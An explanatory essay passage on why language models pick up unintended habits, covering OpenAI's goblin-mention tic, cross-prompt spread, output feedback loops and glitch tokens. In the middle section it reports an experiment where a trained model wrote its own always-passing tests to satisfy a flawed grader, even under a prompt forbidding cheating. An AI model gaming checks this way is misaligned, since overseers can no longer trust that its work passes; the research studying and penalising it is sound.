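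The reward could have made the word more common in either case, since training reinforces a whole answer, including words that didn't raise its score. But if the reward favours playfulness in general, filtering out creature words may not prevent another tic.

### Testing whether the habit spreads

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. To find out whether the habit was spreading to responses without the prompt, the company tracked mentions during training both with and without it. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, the rate might rise from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

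This pattern suggests that the habit spread from one setting to the other, but anything else in training that favoured creature words would also have raised both rates. OpenAI could separate these explanations with the branching design described earlier, by training two copies of a checkpoint from before the personality training, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. This would take much less compute than a full rerun.

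Controlled experiments on smaller models show that such spread can happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on answers that contained the word "Goblin", always with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Afterwards, the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers with that prompt and in 39.4% with other prompts.

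How far a habit spread depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's average activations under each prompt with its activations without a system prompt. Across four habits, the larger this difference, the more closely the habit was tied to its training prompt (an average correlation of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model). When they taught the goblin habit under a prompt called Playful Mentor, it was 61.9 percentage points more common with that prompt than with others. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor, so a habit taught under it may spread less easily than one taught under a generic prompt.

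An earlier stage of training can also affect how widely a model applies an unrelated habit that it learns later. In one experiment, the researchers taught a model to flatter its users under a particular prompt, and the flattery was 20.7 points more common with that prompt than with others. When they first taught the model to mention goblins without any system prompt, the gap shrank to 7.4 points.

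The goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so they don't reproduce what OpenAI did. But Zhao and colleagues also found that a habit can spread beyond its training prompt under reinforcement learning. They trained the Qwen model on programming tasks with a flawed grader that it could satisfy by writing its own test that always passed. The original model never did this, but the trained model cheated on 49.8% of tasks with its training prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating.

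A penalty for changing the answers the model gives without a system prompt largely prevented both kinds of spread. In the Qwen model, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. With a similar penalty during reinforcement learning, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt.

### Habits passed on through reused outputs

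Developers often train a model on answers that earlier models wrote. OpenAI thinks this created a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, some playful answers mentioned goblins, and those answers became training examples, which made mentions of goblins even more common.

A simple invented model shows how such a loop behaves. Suppose that each new model mentions goblins as often as its training examples do, and that human writers never mention them. Let m be the share of examples that the previous model wrote, and let a be the factor by which selection favours answers with goblins. Then

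new rate = m × a × old rate

With m = 0.8 and a = 1.5, mentions of goblins rise by 20% in every generation. If the developer removes the reward, so that a = 1, mentions fall by only 20% per generation, and about half remain after three generations. If the developer also deleted 90% of the examples with goblins, the rate would fall to about 8% of its previous level in one generation.

Unlike the traits in subliminal learning, this habit is visible in the text, so a filter can find it. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, or how many were written by earlier models. The habit could therefore have passed through the data, and the same branching design could measure how much these examples contributed.

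### Removing the cause and checking the next model

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the company's account, though it is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. It supports the claim that the Nerdy prompt was bringing out many of the mentions. It provides little evidence about whether the reward had taught the model the habit, because OpenAI changed which prompts users could choose but didn't retrain the model.

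GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5's training started before the company found the cause. The habit's return shows that the Nerdy prompt was no longer necessary to produce it. But OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's training still included the Nerdy reward, so the reward and the inherited examples are both possible causes.

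As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" (Willison, 2026). An instruction like this can hide a habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could measure how often the model then mentioned creatures.

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 on the July launch of GPT-5.6, reports that OpenAI researchers declared the problem fixed and that the model would now mention goblins in moderation, where they were cute or appropriate. The article gives no figures. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest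 models, which include GPT-6 Astra.

Even a confirmed fix would not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, and much else differs between model generations. The Nerdy reward probably started or strengthened the habit, and a model trained without that reward could probably be equally good without having the habit. OpenAI has not published the comparison that would establish this.

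### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are another kind of accident, and their cause is easier to establish. Developers usually build a tokenizer's fixed vocabulary before they train the model, by finding common strings in a collection of text. If the model then trains on different text, some of those strings may almost never appear. The best-known example, described by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins in 2023, is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) studies how to detect such under-trained tokens automatically.

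A tokenizer can also create such entries by itself. Many tokenizers build long strings by repeatedly joining shorter ones, and each intermediate string keeps its own entry. If an intermediate string nearly always occurs inside a longer one, the tokenizer will hardly ever use the intermediate string's entry.

Under-trained tokens leave traces in the weights because of how training updates them. A language model has an output vector u for each token and calculates the token's score as u·h, where h is the model's final activations. The model then turns all the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability it gives to a token and η is the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent changes that token's output vector by

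η × (1 − p) × h if the token is the correct next one

−η × p × h if it is not

Ordinary tokens receive both kinds of update. A token that never appears receives only the second, so training always pushes its output vector away from the current activations. Because training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction, they tend to become similar. A researcher can average the output vectors of tokens that certainly never appeared, such as placeholders reserved for later use. Other tokens whose vectors have a high cosine similarity to this average are candidates for being unused too.

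In models with separate input and output vectors, the input vector, which represents a token when the model reads it, is a second clue. It receives a gradient only when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears, only weight decay changes the vector, and it shrinks it, so an unusually short input vector suggests an unused token. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting values.

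These clues can also pick out tokens that are merely rare, so the researcher should check each candidate by asking the model to repeat it, which is easy for a token the model has learned, and by counting how often it appears in the training data, if the data are available. Anyone with the model's weights can do all of this except the count, whereas the goblin investigation needed private logs and rewards.

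### Why recurrence is not enough

Like the watermark detector, unused tokens recur across seeds as long as the runs share a tokenizer and training text. But predicting text doesn't require a model to have tokens it can't use. Without weight decay, the unused input vectors will hold different random numbers in each run, so the models may still respond differently to the same glitch token.

The accident can also pass to later models. GPT-3 reused GPT-2's tokenizer, so any entry that was rare in both models' training text would be under-trained in both. A tokenizer built from the new model's own training text would avoid most of these entries, and researchers can test this with little compute on a small model.

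OpenAI doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds, so the goblin case provides no direct evidence about whether the habit would recur across them. The habit did recur from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, but those models were not independent samples, because a reward or a set of examples can carry over from one model to the next. A developer who finds the same habit in several generations should list what the models share, including the tokenizer, the reward signals and any text written by earlier models, and vary those before concluding that the task requires the habit.
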